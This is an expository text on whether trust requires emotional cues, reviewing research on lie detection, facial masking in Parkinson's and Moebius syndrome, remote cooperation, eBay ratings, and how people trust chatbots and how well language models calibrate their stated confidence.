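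In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) concluded that people miss lies mainly because the signs of lying are weak, rather than because they look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018), a communication researcher, notes that people all over the world believe liars avoid eye contact, but Hartwig and Bond found that people hardly use eye contact when they judge someone. People respond much more to whether the speaker seems unsure or incompetent, and these impressions are somewhat related to lying.

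A 2003 review led by Bella DePaulo had already examined 158 possible signs of lying. Most had little or no relationship with lying, and the typical difference between liars and truth-tellers was about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped almost completely. In 2019 the psychologist Timothy Luke argued that even these small differences may be overestimates, because many of the studies were small and journals tend to publish striking results.

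Very brief facial expressions, called micro expressions, exist but are rare. In 2008 Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke showed people pleasant and unpleasant pictures and asked them to respond with either a genuine or a false expression. They then examined video of 697 expressions frame by frame. Micro expressions appeared in 2% of them, and never across the whole face. Every participant showed some inconsistent emotion at least once, usually for longer than a micro expression lasts. Ekman and Friesen were therefore right that people show feelings they are trying to hide. Yet untrained observers did only slightly better than chance at telling the real expressions from the false ones.

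### Frightened travellers and loyal employees

An officer who correctly recognises fear still has to work out what caused it. Passengers may be afraid of flying, of missing a connection or of the officer. A 2008 review for the US Department of Defense, which GAO cites, found no scientific evidence that anyone can infer future behaviour or intentions from bodily signs of nervousness.

The polygraph has the same problem, although it measures those signs directly. It records breathing, sweating, and heart and blood vessel activity while an examiner asks questions. In 2003 the US National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific event can distinguish lies from truth well above chance, though well below perfection, when the people tested haven't learned to beat them. Screening employees for possible spies is much harder. The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them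 spies, and a test more accurate than it thought likely in practice. If the threshold were set to catch eight of the spies, nearly 1,600 loyal employees would also fail. If it were set so that only about 40 loyal employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

Recognising an emotion from someone's face is itself uncertain. A 2019 review led by Lisa Feldman Barrett found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time. They also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. A scowl is therefore only moderate evidence of anger, and the lack of one is poor evidence that someone is calm.

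Other researchers think faces are more informative than this. In 2021 Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used machine learning to analyse about 6 million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. The two findings are compatible, because a pattern that is clear across millions of videos can still be of little help in reading one person's face in an airport queue.

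### Do high-stakes lies leak more?

Defenders of leakage theory reasonably object that a student who lies about a film for course credit has little to fear, so there may be no strong emotion to leak. In 2012 ten Brinke and Porter studied much more serious lies, using televised appeals by people whose relatives were missing. Some of these people had killed the relative, and their faces showed less convincing grief and more traces of happiness than the other relatives' faces did. In 2018 David Matsumoto and Hyisung Hwang reported that brief negative expressions helped to distinguish liars from truth-tellers in a staged experiment about planned wrongdoing, the kind of lie that SPOT was meant to catch. Both teams coded recordings, but officers at a checkpoint can't replay a passenger's face. A 2019 experiment also found that people who had used Ekman's training tool for micro expressions detected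 lies no better than people who had not.

High stakes also affect honest people. Bond and DePaulo found that people who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive, and suggested that honest people who worry about their credibility may look like the popular image of a liar. Ekman himself warned against mistaking an honest person's fear for a sign of lying, and named the error after Othello, who takes his wife's fear as proof that she has betrayed him. High stakes make lies easier to detect only if they frighten liars more than they frighten honest people.

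Asking travellers better questions seems to expose more lies than watching them more closely. In 2014 Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando sent volunteers with false cover stories through security at international airports. Security staff who looked for suspicious behaviour caught fewer than 5% of them. Staff who asked open questions about what the travellers had said, such as details that someone from a particular town ought to know, caught 66%. Security Magazine reported a 20-fold advantage. A false story is hard to keep up under unexpected questions, regardless of the teller's facial expression.

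### Trusting without reading faces

Trust between people works surprisingly well given how bad they are at spotting lies. Levine's explanation, truth-default theory, is that people normally presume others are honest and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a story that conflicts with known facts.

The presumption pays because most statements are true. The laboratory figures conceal this, since experimenters usually present equal numbers of truths and lies, a habit that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines in a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data. If a share *h* of statements is honest, and people go on recognising 61% of truths and 47% of lies, their accuracy is

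0.61*h* + 0.47(1 − *h*)

When 90% of statements are honest, someone who judges honesty from faces would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. The person who believed everything would miss every lie, but the person judging faces would still miss about half of them and would wrongly suspect more than a third of the honest speakers.

People usually discover lies by means other than watching the liar. In 2002 Levine and colleagues asked 202 students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had learned of it from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often well after the event. Only about 2% had relied entirely on what the liar said and did at the time. The study does not rule out a role for impressions, because students could describe only lies they had eventually discovered, and a vague dislike that made someone avoid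 a stranger would not have counted.

If Levine is right, much of the trust between people rests on the general honesty of others and the likelihood that lies will come out. That weakens the first premise of the argument from missing cues, that people ground their trust in one another on affective cues. The findings on lie detection count against the second premise, at least for trust in what people say, because emotional signs are poor evidence of lying even when a liar has good reason to be afraid.

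That makes trust reasonable only where most people are honest and where people usually discover a lie before it does too much damage. An airport meets the first condition but not the second, because discovering an attacker's lie after take-off is too late. Airports therefore scan everyone's bags, which works equally well whether or not a passenger looks nervous.

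## People who are trusted although their faces cannot be read

People often have to trust others whose feelings they cannot see, such as a friend whose face no longer moves or a seller in another city whom they will never meet. If reasonable trust required emotional cues, it would be unreasonable to trust either of them.

### Feeling behind a still face

Parkinson's disease slows movement, including facial movement. Doctors call the resulting loss of expression facial masking. According to *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease*, a research review, people with masking feel emotions as much as before but cannot show them properly. In one experiment, researchers gave participants a surprise present. About 84% of the healthy participants smiled, compared with 73% of those with Parkinson's. Only 36% of those with Parkinson's smiled in the way that wrinkles the corners of the eyes. If everyone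 liked the present, an observer judging pleasure by smiles would have misjudged about 27% of the patients and 16% of the healthy participants.

Moebius syndrome is much rarer, occurring in 2 to 20 births per million. Two pairs of nerves in the head develop abnormally, which usually paralyses both sides of the face for life. *Training in Compensatory Strategies Enhances Rapport in Interactions* (Michael, Bogart and colleagues, 2015) describes a comparison of 37 Americans with the syndrome and 37 similar people without it. The groups did not differ in depression or anxiety, but people with the syndrome scored lower on social competence.

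A completely paralysed face looks the same whether the person is friendly or not, so its lack of a smile, like that of a text box, is not evidence of unfriendliness. Studies of facial masking and paralysis show that people find this hard to act on.

### What observers infer

The psychologist Kathleen Bogart, who has Moebius syndrome, writes in The Conversation's *Facial expressions are key to first impressions* that strangers have asked people with facial paralysis whether they were having a stroke, and have assumed they were unfriendly, unhappy or intellectually disabled. In experiments, Bogart and colleagues showed people short videos of strangers with facial paralysis or Parkinson's. Viewers thought those with severe impairments were less happy and less sociable than those with mild ones, and viewers were also less interested in becoming friends with them.

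First impressions can be much more accurate than this. Bogart cites a 1993 study in which people watched silent clips, up to 30 seconds long, of teachers at work. The viewers' ratings of the teachers closely matched those of the teachers' students and supervisors. Gestures and expressions are probably part of good teaching, so the clips showed some of the skill being rated, whereas a paralysed face shows only that some nerves or muscles don't work.

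Facial paralysis also makes people look less trustworthy and likeable, according to ratings of photographs of smiling patients in *Association of Facial Paralysis With Perceptions of Personality and Physical Traits* (2020). Patients who felt better about their own faces were rated as more trustworthy. These ratings were probably inaccurate, because Jaeger and colleagues found that people can't tell from a photograph who is trustworthy, even when the face moves normally.

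Medical training doesn't prevent the mistake. Linda Tickle-Degnen, who studies masking at Tufts University, says in the American Parkinson Disease Association's *Facial Masking* that masking can lead even expert practitioners to perceive deception and hostility. For *Culture, Gender and Health Care Stigma* (2011), Tickle-Degnen, Zebrowitz and Ma asked 284 American and Taiwanese health practitioners to judge 24 patients with Parkinson's, and they thought patients with more masking were more depressed and less sociable. WYSO's *Doctors May Misread Expressions When Seeing A Parkinson's Patient* (2011) notes that such impressions could lead a doctor to diagnose depression in someone who does not have it.

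Older adults make similar judgements about people their own age, especially about women. In one experiment, they watched parts of videotaped interviews with people who had Parkinson's. They expected women with more masking to be less supportive, and were less interested in getting to know them, but masking did not affect these judgements of men. *The Detrimental Effects of Atypical Nonverbal Behavior on Older Adults' First Impressions* (Hemmesch, 2014) also found that masking harmed impressions of women more than those of men, and that it mattered more when observers were thinking about emotional support than about practical help. People probably expect women to be more expressive, so they notice a woman's still face more and judge her more negatively for it.

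Knowing someone well doesn't always help either. In interviews with nine people with Parkinson's and their partners, the partners had often mistaken masking for a bad mood or a lack of care or interest. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, they had underestimated the benevolence of someone they lived with. A scoping review, *Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson's disease*, reports that people with Parkinson's hid their symptoms or avoided company because they expected others to judge them badly, and that in one study masking predicted a poor quality of life better than depression did.

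### Learning to look elsewhere

Many people with facial paralysis express themselves in other ways. One woman with Moebius syndrome told researchers that she had trained her voice to convey what her face could not. *Compensatory Expressive Behavior for Facial Paralysis* (Bogart, Tickle-Degnen and Ambady, 2012) compared 13 people born with facial paralysis with 14 who acquired it later. Those born with it used more emotional words, varied their voices more, and laughed and gestured more.

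Oregon State University reported on an experiment in which about 120 people judged recordings of people with facial paralysis, using the face, the voice, the body or some combination of these. People with expressive voices and bodies made a better impression, even when their paralysis was severe. People can learn to be more expressive in these ways. After Michael and colleagues taught teenagers with Moebius syndrome to use more gestures and other forms of expression, observers saw more rapport in their conversations. The teenagers' conversation partners, who did not have the syndrome, gestured more too.

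Parkinson's disease can flatten the voice and reduce body movements as well as make the face hard to read, as Tickle-Degnen and Doyle Lyons (2004) explain in *Practitioners' impressions of patients with Parkinson's disease*. For some patients, words are the best remaining way to show what they feel.

Observers can also be trained. Bogart and Tickle-Degnen (2014), in *Looking beyond the face*, taught undergraduates about facial paralysis and told them to base their impressions on the voice and body. These students then rated people with facial paralysis as more sociable than untrained students did. Telling some of the trained students whether their judgements were correct made no further difference.

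Less biased judgements are not necessarily more accurate, though. *Web-based sensitivity training for interacting with facial paralysis* (Zhang, Bogart and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger online experiment with 466 people. One group practised recognising emotions from posture and learned not to rely on the face. The other received only medical information and practised recognising emotions from ordinary faces. Everyone then watched six clips of about 20 seconds each, in which two people with Moebius syndrome described events that had made them happy, sad or angry.

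Both groups chose the right emotion from a list of six between 50% and 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The training did not improve their accuracy, and the trained group was slightly worse at recognising sadness. This may be because a paralysed face tends to look sad, so people who relied on the face would have been right about the sad stories by coincidence.

Trained participants did think the emotions were more intense, by about a third of a standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the two speakers how strongly they had felt, so it is unclear whether the training corrected a tendency to see people with paralysed faces as unemotional or introduced a tendency to exaggerate their emotions.

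Trained participants paid less attention to the face and more to the body, but no more to the words, which may be why the training failed to improve accuracy. Accuracy was higher among participants who relied more on the words (a correlation of 0.45) and lower among those who relied more on the face (−0.31). The researchers had not planned this analysis, and careful participants may simply have listened better and answered better. Still, it makes sense that listening to people describe an event was the best way to find out what they had felt at it.

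### Cooperating at a distance

People who work together remotely may never see each other's faces, even though their faces move normally. Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, compared face-to-face meetings with video, telephone and text chat. They had 66 groups of three strangers play an investment game for 30 rounds. In each round, every player received 30 tokens, worth a cent each, and could invest them privately or with the group. Private investments doubled. Group investments tripled, and the players then shared the proceeds equally, so a player who put *g* tokens into a group fund of *G* ended the round with

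2(30 − *g*) + *G* tokens

If everyone invests everything with the group, *G* is 90 and each player gets 90 tokens. If nobody invests anything, each gets 60. A player who keeps all 30 tokens while the other two contribute all of theirs gets 120, and the other two get 60 each. Every five rounds, the top earner also got a bonus, which made cheating even more tempting.

The groups talked after every fifth round. Groups that used text chat earned significantly less than the others and reported trusting each other less in a questionnaire afterwards. Groups that used video or the telephone earned about as much in total as those that met in person. But they took longer to start cooperating fully, and their cooperation fell more between discussions, as players broke agreements and others retaliated.

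The telephone groups did almost as well as the video groups, even though the video was high quality with near eye contact and the conference phones were cheap. Seeing faces therefore added little to hearing voices. Similarly, Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies better when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see them.

Players who used text chat had good reason to trust each other less, because they broke more agreements. Bos and colleagues suggest that people who cannot see or hear each other are less aware of one another, and so feel less inhibited about cheating. Text may therefore have made people less trustworthy as well as harder to judge. (In DeSteno's experiment, text chat did not reduce trust, but players there made a single decision and had no chance to be cheated first.)

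*Why Distance Matters* (Bradner and Mark, 2002) found that distance alone can have a similar effect. Participants worked with a partner by video or instant messenger. Those who believed their partner was in a distant city were more likely to deceive that partner, and cooperated less at first, than those who believed their partner was in the same city.

These problems can fade as people get to know each other. Wilson, Straus and McEvily (2006), in *All in due time*, followed groups of three for three weeks. Members of groups that communicated by computer trusted each other less at first than members of groups that met in person, but their trust eventually reached the same level. Scissors, Gill and Gergle (2008) also note that trust in text-based groups can reach similar levels given enough time. People who communicate by text still learn whether others keep their promises, but more slowly.

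People who can't see each other can also build trust faster by talking about themselves first. *Trust without touch* (Zheng, Veinott and Bos, 2002) found that strangers who got acquainted by text chat before working together trusted each other almost as much as those who had met. Seeing a picture of the other person was also better than doing nothing beforehand. The picture probably didn't show who was trustworthy, but it may have helped by leading people to expect cooperation, which gave them more reason to cooperate themselves.

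What people say to each other also matters. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2020) had people talk face to face, on Facebook or in an anonymous chat before playing a game. In the game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. The players who received money became more trustworthy after talking, mostly because they followed a norm of returning a fair share, which people can agree on in writing.

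### Ratings from strangers

Buyers on the auction site eBay usually pay a seller they can't get to know first, then wait for the goods. To reduce the risk, eBay let buyers and sellers rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after every sale. A seller's score, shown next to every item, was the number of people who had rated them positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) explain that such a system informs buyers about a seller's past behaviour and gives the seller a reason to keep behaving well.

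The value of a good score is hard to measure from ordinary sales, because experienced sellers may also write better descriptions and have better goods. Resnick and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with John Swanson, a dealer in old postcards and a co-author of the paper, who had a score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. Swanson prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which to sell under one of seven new names. Buyers had no way of knowing that they would get the same service whichever name he used.

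Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his usual name and 56% under the new ones. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to almost 19%.

Even a modest premium can make honesty profitable. Suppose that an established dealer sells a lot for $10.81 and a new seller gets $10 for the same lot. The dealer could cheat a buyer by keeping $8 worth of postcards. If this forced the dealer to start again under a new name, each later sale would bring in 81 cents less, and the loss would exceed the gain after

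8 / 0.81 ≈ 10 sales

Swanson listed dozens of lots a week, so this would not take long. The loss serves as security, like the passport a neighbour leaves when borrowing a ladder. It works only if buyers pay new sellers less, because otherwise a cheat could escape a bad score by registering again. This means that honest newcomers are paid less too. Swanson's new identities were as reliable as his old one, but buyers still offered them less.

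In practice, one dissatisfied customer will not force a dealer with 2,000 good ratings to start again. Even new sellers may not be hurt by a few bad ratings. In a second experiment, some of Swanson's new identities had one or two negative ratings, and the researchers found no effect on what buyers would pay. Ratings probably deter regular cheating better than occasional cheating.

Buyers would have been right to pay some attention to those ratings. Resnick and colleagues examined eBay sales from one day in 1999 by sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings. When the seller had no earlier complaints, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with 2.5% (7 of 280) when the seller had one. On a $15 purchase, that difference is worth about 27 cents, even if the buyer loses the whole price when something goes wrong. An experiment with 35 pairs of lots could easily miss such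 a small discount, so buyers may have been responding sensibly to the ratings.

Buyers may have been right to prefer the established name but paid too much extra for it. None of the 658 sales by sellers with at least 500 positive ratings and at most one complaint led to a neutral or negative rating. By these figures, buying from a seller with a short but clean record adds less than one percentage point of risk, yet buyers in the postcard experiment paid the new sellers about 8% less. The real difference in risk may be larger, because some of Swanson's new identities had no record at all for their first sales, and complaints may understate how often things go wrong.

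### Inflated and invented ratings

Sellers on eBay received negative ratings only about 1% of the time, and only about half of buyers left a rating. Resnick and colleagues compare leaving a positive rating to saying thank you. Some buyers may also give praise in the hope of receiving praise in return, especially if they sell things themselves.

If unhappy buyers are less likely to leave ratings, a good score can hide many problems. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 buyers are unhappy, but 45 of them leave no rating. If 500 buyers leave ratings, five of the ratings are negative, and the seller appears to disappoint 1% of customers when the true figure is 5%. Such scores can still help buyers choose between sellers if unhappy customers are equally likely to stay silent about each one. They are less useful for deciding whether any of the sellers is good enough.

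People can also invent ratings. To prepare their second experiment, Resnick and colleagues used fictitious accounts to buy postcards from three of the new identities, then left complaints that the goods were not as described. eBay accepted ratings only from people who had completed a sale, but these purchases qualified. A seller could use the same method to praise their own shop or damage a competitor's. A high score is much easier to fake when a seller can invent customers than when earning it takes thousands of real sales.

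### Motives, shame and lawsuits

Neither a still face nor a text box gives evidence about motives, so people have to rely on what else they know, and they know much more about other people than about AI systems. A friend with Parkinson's had ordinary human feelings before becoming ill and can say that they are still there. Doctors also know that the disease can make a face still without removing the person's feelings. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the friend has the same goodwill as before. A chatbot has no earlier, more expressive version whose goodwill a user could remember.

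Some of the difficulties with text may not apply to AI systems. Players in the investment game broke more agreements when they communicated by text, perhaps because they were less aware of the people they were cheating. An AI system that has only ever communicated by text has no better in-person behavior for text to worsen. The poor results of text chat between people are therefore not a good estimate of how an AI system will behave, though this does not make the system trustworthy.

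The comparison with eBay has a more serious limit. Sellers want money and usually care what others think of them. If they cheat, they may feel ashamed, buyers can sue them, and the site can ban them. These penalties give buyers a reason to trust sellers whose feelings they know nothing about. There is no good evidence that losing a customer or a lawsuit would matter to an AI system in the same way.

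A bad record would matter to the company that runs an AI system, so the company has a reason to make the system dependable. But the company may not know how the system will behave in a situation it has not tested, whereas a postcard dealer can decide to send the postcards. A company can also replace the system and keep the name, so a good record may belong to a version that customers no longer use.

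## Conversation partners made only of text

Someone typing to a chatbot has no face or voice to judge. Research published in 2026 suggests that people still warm to, believe and take advice from machines that offer little more than answers.

### Making friends with an invented student

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can come to feel close to an AI in a short written conversation. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering questions about themselves. The 492 university students in the study spent 15 minutes typing answers and reading a partner's. Some got small-talk questions, and others got "deep-talk" questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship.

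The researchers had collected the human answers in advance from people in a laboratory, and used those of six people picked at random. For the AI's answers, they asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, to invent six typical students and reply as each would. Participants had to wait a few seconds for some replies, which made the exchange seem live even though no partner was present.

Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles overlapping to different degrees. In the first study, they all believed the partner was human. After deep talk, those who had read the AI's answers gave an average rating of 4.48, compared with 3.85 for those who had read people's answers. After small talk, ratings were higher for the human answers (4.33 versus 3.82), but that difference may be due to chance (p = .09). Kleinert and colleagues had predicted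 that people would feel closer to humans, especially after deep talk.

The AI's answers may have worked better because they were more revealing. A program that counts words about oneself, emotions and other people gave the AI's deep-talk answers an average score of 38 and the human ones 32. Participants felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher (a correlation of 0.24), and revealed slightly more about themselves when the partner was the AI. But this explanation is based on only 12 sets of deep-talk answers, six from each source, and the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

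Telling a stranger something private is risky because the stranger could misuse it, and Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back for this reason. The students PaLM 2 invented took no such risk, since they had no secrets and the memories they shared had never happened. Their openness was therefore not an honest signal of anything, but participants responded to it as if it were.

The second study used only deep talk and varied whether participants thought their partner was an AI or a human. Those who thought it was an AI felt less close to it (3.72 compared with 4.17), although the answers came from the same sources. They also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198. Their feeling of closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation. Current models are much more capable than PaLM 2 and might increase closeness more.

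Feeling close to someone is different from trusting them. The researchers tried to measure trust with a game in which participants could send real money to their partner. But because 47% of participants sent the maximum, the amounts varied too little to compare the groups, and the researchers did not analyse the results. The study therefore can't show whether people trusted the AI as much as they trusted humans. It suggests that many people will risk a small sum on a partner they know only from 15 minutes of text.

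### Machines that seem surer than people

Whether to follow someone's advice depends more on how likely they are to be right than on how close one feels to them. People judge this partly by how confident an adviser seems, which they infer from speed, movement and tone of voice as well as words. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied how people judge confidence when the adviser is a machine. They ran seven experiments, each with between 52 and 113 participants, and published their plans in advance.

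In the basic task, an observer watched someone choose which of two squares of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The observer then rated, from 0 to 100, how confident the chooser seemed. Observers had already done the task, so they knew how hard it was. They believed they were watching another participant in some rounds and a robot or computer algorithm in others. In fact, the researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the "person" and the "machine" were equally fast and accurate.

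Observers thought that the machine was more confident in every version of the experiment except one:

| What observers watched | Confidence attributed to the person | Confidence attributed to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, with human-like timing | 46 | 54 |
| Finding a pattern, with fast, regular timing | 52 | 64 |
| The same, with an "algorithm" instead of a robot | 48 | 57 |
| Choosing which country has more people | 59 | 63 |
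| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

Observers also judged confidence by behaviour. They thought a quick answer was more confident than a slow one, whether it seemed to come from a person or a robot. When the pattern was easier to see, the chooser seemed more confident if the choice was correct, but slightly less confident if it was wrong. People's real confidence follows the same rule, presumably because they tend to notice when they have got something easy wrong. So the observers understood confidence well, but they still thought the robot was more confident than a person who behaved identically.

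The extra credit seems to come from beliefs about what machines are good at. In the last experiment, observers first watched two algorithms and learned after each choice whether it was correct. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made the two equally accurate and stopped giving feedback. Observers still thought the formerly better algorithm was more confident (59 compared with 55) and rated it more trustworthy. It was reasonable to expect that algorithm to keep doing better, but the observers were wrong because its performance had changed without their knowing.

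Beliefs about machines may also explain the result for emotions, since people tend to think computers are bad at reading them. However, the overall average obscures an effect of order, because observers thought that whichever they watched second, the person or the algorithm, was more confident. Confidence ratings rose during this experiment, which by itself would favour whichever came second.

One experiment tested whether people act on such impressions. Participants did the pattern task, then saw what another participant or an algorithm had chosen, and could change their answer. They changed it in about 30% of the cases where the adviser disagreed, and Colombatto and Fleming report that they did so more often for the algorithm. The size of the difference is unclear, because the paper's estimates for the two advisers imply that people switched in well over half of these cases, which does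 not fit the overall figure of 30%.

The "machines" in these experiments were also very simple. They made choices and said nothing, and in some versions earlier human participants had actually made the choices. The results show what people assume when they believe a machine is answering, not how they respond to a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs. The extra confidence also shrank as observers in the pattern task saw more of the machine's choices, so regular users of a system may be less prone to the illusion.

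### Ginger instead of chemotherapy

Unlike these silent machines, a chatbot has a manner of speaking. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational manner makes people believe false information. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted a question from a prepared list and got an incorrect answer, in either a more or a less conversational style.

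Participants found the conversational version more credible. Some of the answers were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

Liao and Sundar explain the effect by a common belief that machines are mechanical and cannot exercise judgement or detect emotions. The conversational style made participants less likely to think of the assistant in this way. That belief is not always fair to a machine, but here it would have protected people, and a friendly manner was enough to weaken it. A program can phrase a false answer just as pleasantly as a true one. (Companies also train some chatbots to sound warm, which raises further problems.)

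The researchers also tried giving people a way to check the answers. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could click a button to check it, and some had to click before they could continue. The icon alone did not affect trust. Trust fell only among those who clicked. Nearly half of the participants who had a choice clicked. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the optional button may look more effective than it is.

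### What goes missing with the voice

These experiments suggest that people trust machines even though, according to the argument from missing cues, they lack their usual ground for trust.

The lack of a face and voice also means that people get fewer warnings that an answer may be wrong. Someone who is unsure often pauses, trails off or looks uneasy, and listeners notice, as they did in the lie detection research. A chatbot's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that because AI output usually lacks cues such as tone of voice, people rely instead on what they already believe about machines.

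The evidence for this is indirect, since none of these studies compared a hesitant chatbot with a fluent one. But observers took slow answers as a sign of doubt, even from a robot, so they would probably use other signs of hesitation if they had them. A chatbot's speed is a poor sign of doubt, because a slow reply may only mean that many people are using the service.

### Putting doubt into words

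An AI system can instead state how confident it is. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use such statements by giving 184 participants 20 difficult logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose one of five answers, saw an AI's suggestion labelled as high, moderate or slight confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was a script that gave the correct answer to half of the puzzles. Its suggestions were still useful, because people in a pilot study had got only about 26% right by themselves.

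The researchers also scripted the AI's confidence. For eight puzzles, the AI was highly confident when right and only slightly confident when wrong. For seven, the pattern was reversed, and for the remaining five, its confidence was moderate. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched the correctness of its advice, but by only 2 points when it did not.

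Participants largely followed the AI's stated confidence. They were about three times as likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion when the AI was highly confident as when it was slightly confident. Too little confidence also did harm, because people usually ignored good advice that came with doubts. When the AI was slightly confident, participants who had started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice 5.96 times as often as they accepted it, compared with 0.53 times as often when it was highly confident.

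The exact size of these effects is uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the puzzles with matching confidence were different from those without it, so some may have been easier to solve with help. It is also unclear how well the results apply outside puzzles. Still, they suggest that a few words about confidence can partly replace a hesitant voice if those words are accurate.

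### How well models judge their own answers

A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, using 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. A gap of this size is harmless for many purposes, but someone who needs to be at least 85% sure before acting would wrongly act on the typical answer if they relied on the model's stated confidence.

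The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which the average does not show. In one task, they were given a person's sex and current age and asked to guess the age at death, then state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the margin was one year, they gave an average probability of 34%, but the true figure, based on US life tables, was about 10%. When it was 20 years, they gave 81% and the true figure was 92%. Their confidence changed too little with the difficulty of the question, so it was least reliable on hard questions, where users most needed a warning.

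Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people have the same fault. So a friend's hesitant voice isn't a perfect guide either, and it would be unfair to expect a machine to be perfect.

Better models also make fewer of these errors. Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On the lifespan task, their average confidence was 54%, and their guesses had a 54% chance of being right. The other models' average confidence was 67%, but their guesses had a 53% chance of being right. The reasoning models' confidence also tracked the true probabilities much more closely (a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48).

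ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models with a human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions that they had kept private. Some of the questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of being right, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a model is right 60% of the time. If it always says 60%, it scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it always says 90%, it scores 0.33. A model can therefore expect its best score when it states its real chance of being right.

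The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. The volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105. This suggests that some models can match a person at this kind of task, though one volunteer's score is weak evidence about people in general. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by choosing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence.

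The confidence of those five models was not necessarily inaccurate, because the Brier score also depends on how often a model answers correctly. The imaginary model with perfectly accurate 60% confidence scores 0.24, which is also worse than random guessing. But the worst of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was severely overconfident on some kinds of question.

Weak models can be much worse than this. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), some models answered 16% to 29% of a set of difficult questions correctly, but stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models often say they are almost certain, regardless of whether they are right. The probabilities they calculate for each possible next word are a better guide to whether the answer is correct, but chatbot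 users do not normally see them.

### Harder questions and newer models

The best current models answer most ordinary test questions correctly, so their judgement of what they can solve matters most on problems near the limit of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They removed 13 that people or the model had already solved, or that had no clear answer as stated, and had it attempt the other 87.

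The model solved nine problems that mathematicians had left open. This is impressive, but it had given itself an average chance of 62% on each problem, which would mean about 54 solutions. Part of the gap probably arose because the model chose problems it believed it could solve, and such a list will include many whose difficulty it underestimated.

The model was better at identifying the more promising problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance (24%), and 5 of the other 70 (7%). In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher chance about 71% of the time. These figures are rough because the model solved only nine problems. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence can help mathematicians choose which problems to work on, but not judge whether to expect a solution.

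When a friend hesitates before answering, the pause can help a listener decide which answers to check first, even though it doesn't show exactly how sure the friend is. Stated confidence from a good model is already a fair replacement for this cue, as long as people use it to rank answers and don't read it as a probability.

Models can also say that they don't know, and they differ enormously in how often they do. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, so when it lacked the answer it almost always held back or gave only part of one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. Its overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46. It must therefore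 have got about 22% wrong, which leaves 10% that it declined or answered only in part:

P(wrong answer | not correct) = 22 / (22 + 10) ≈ 69%

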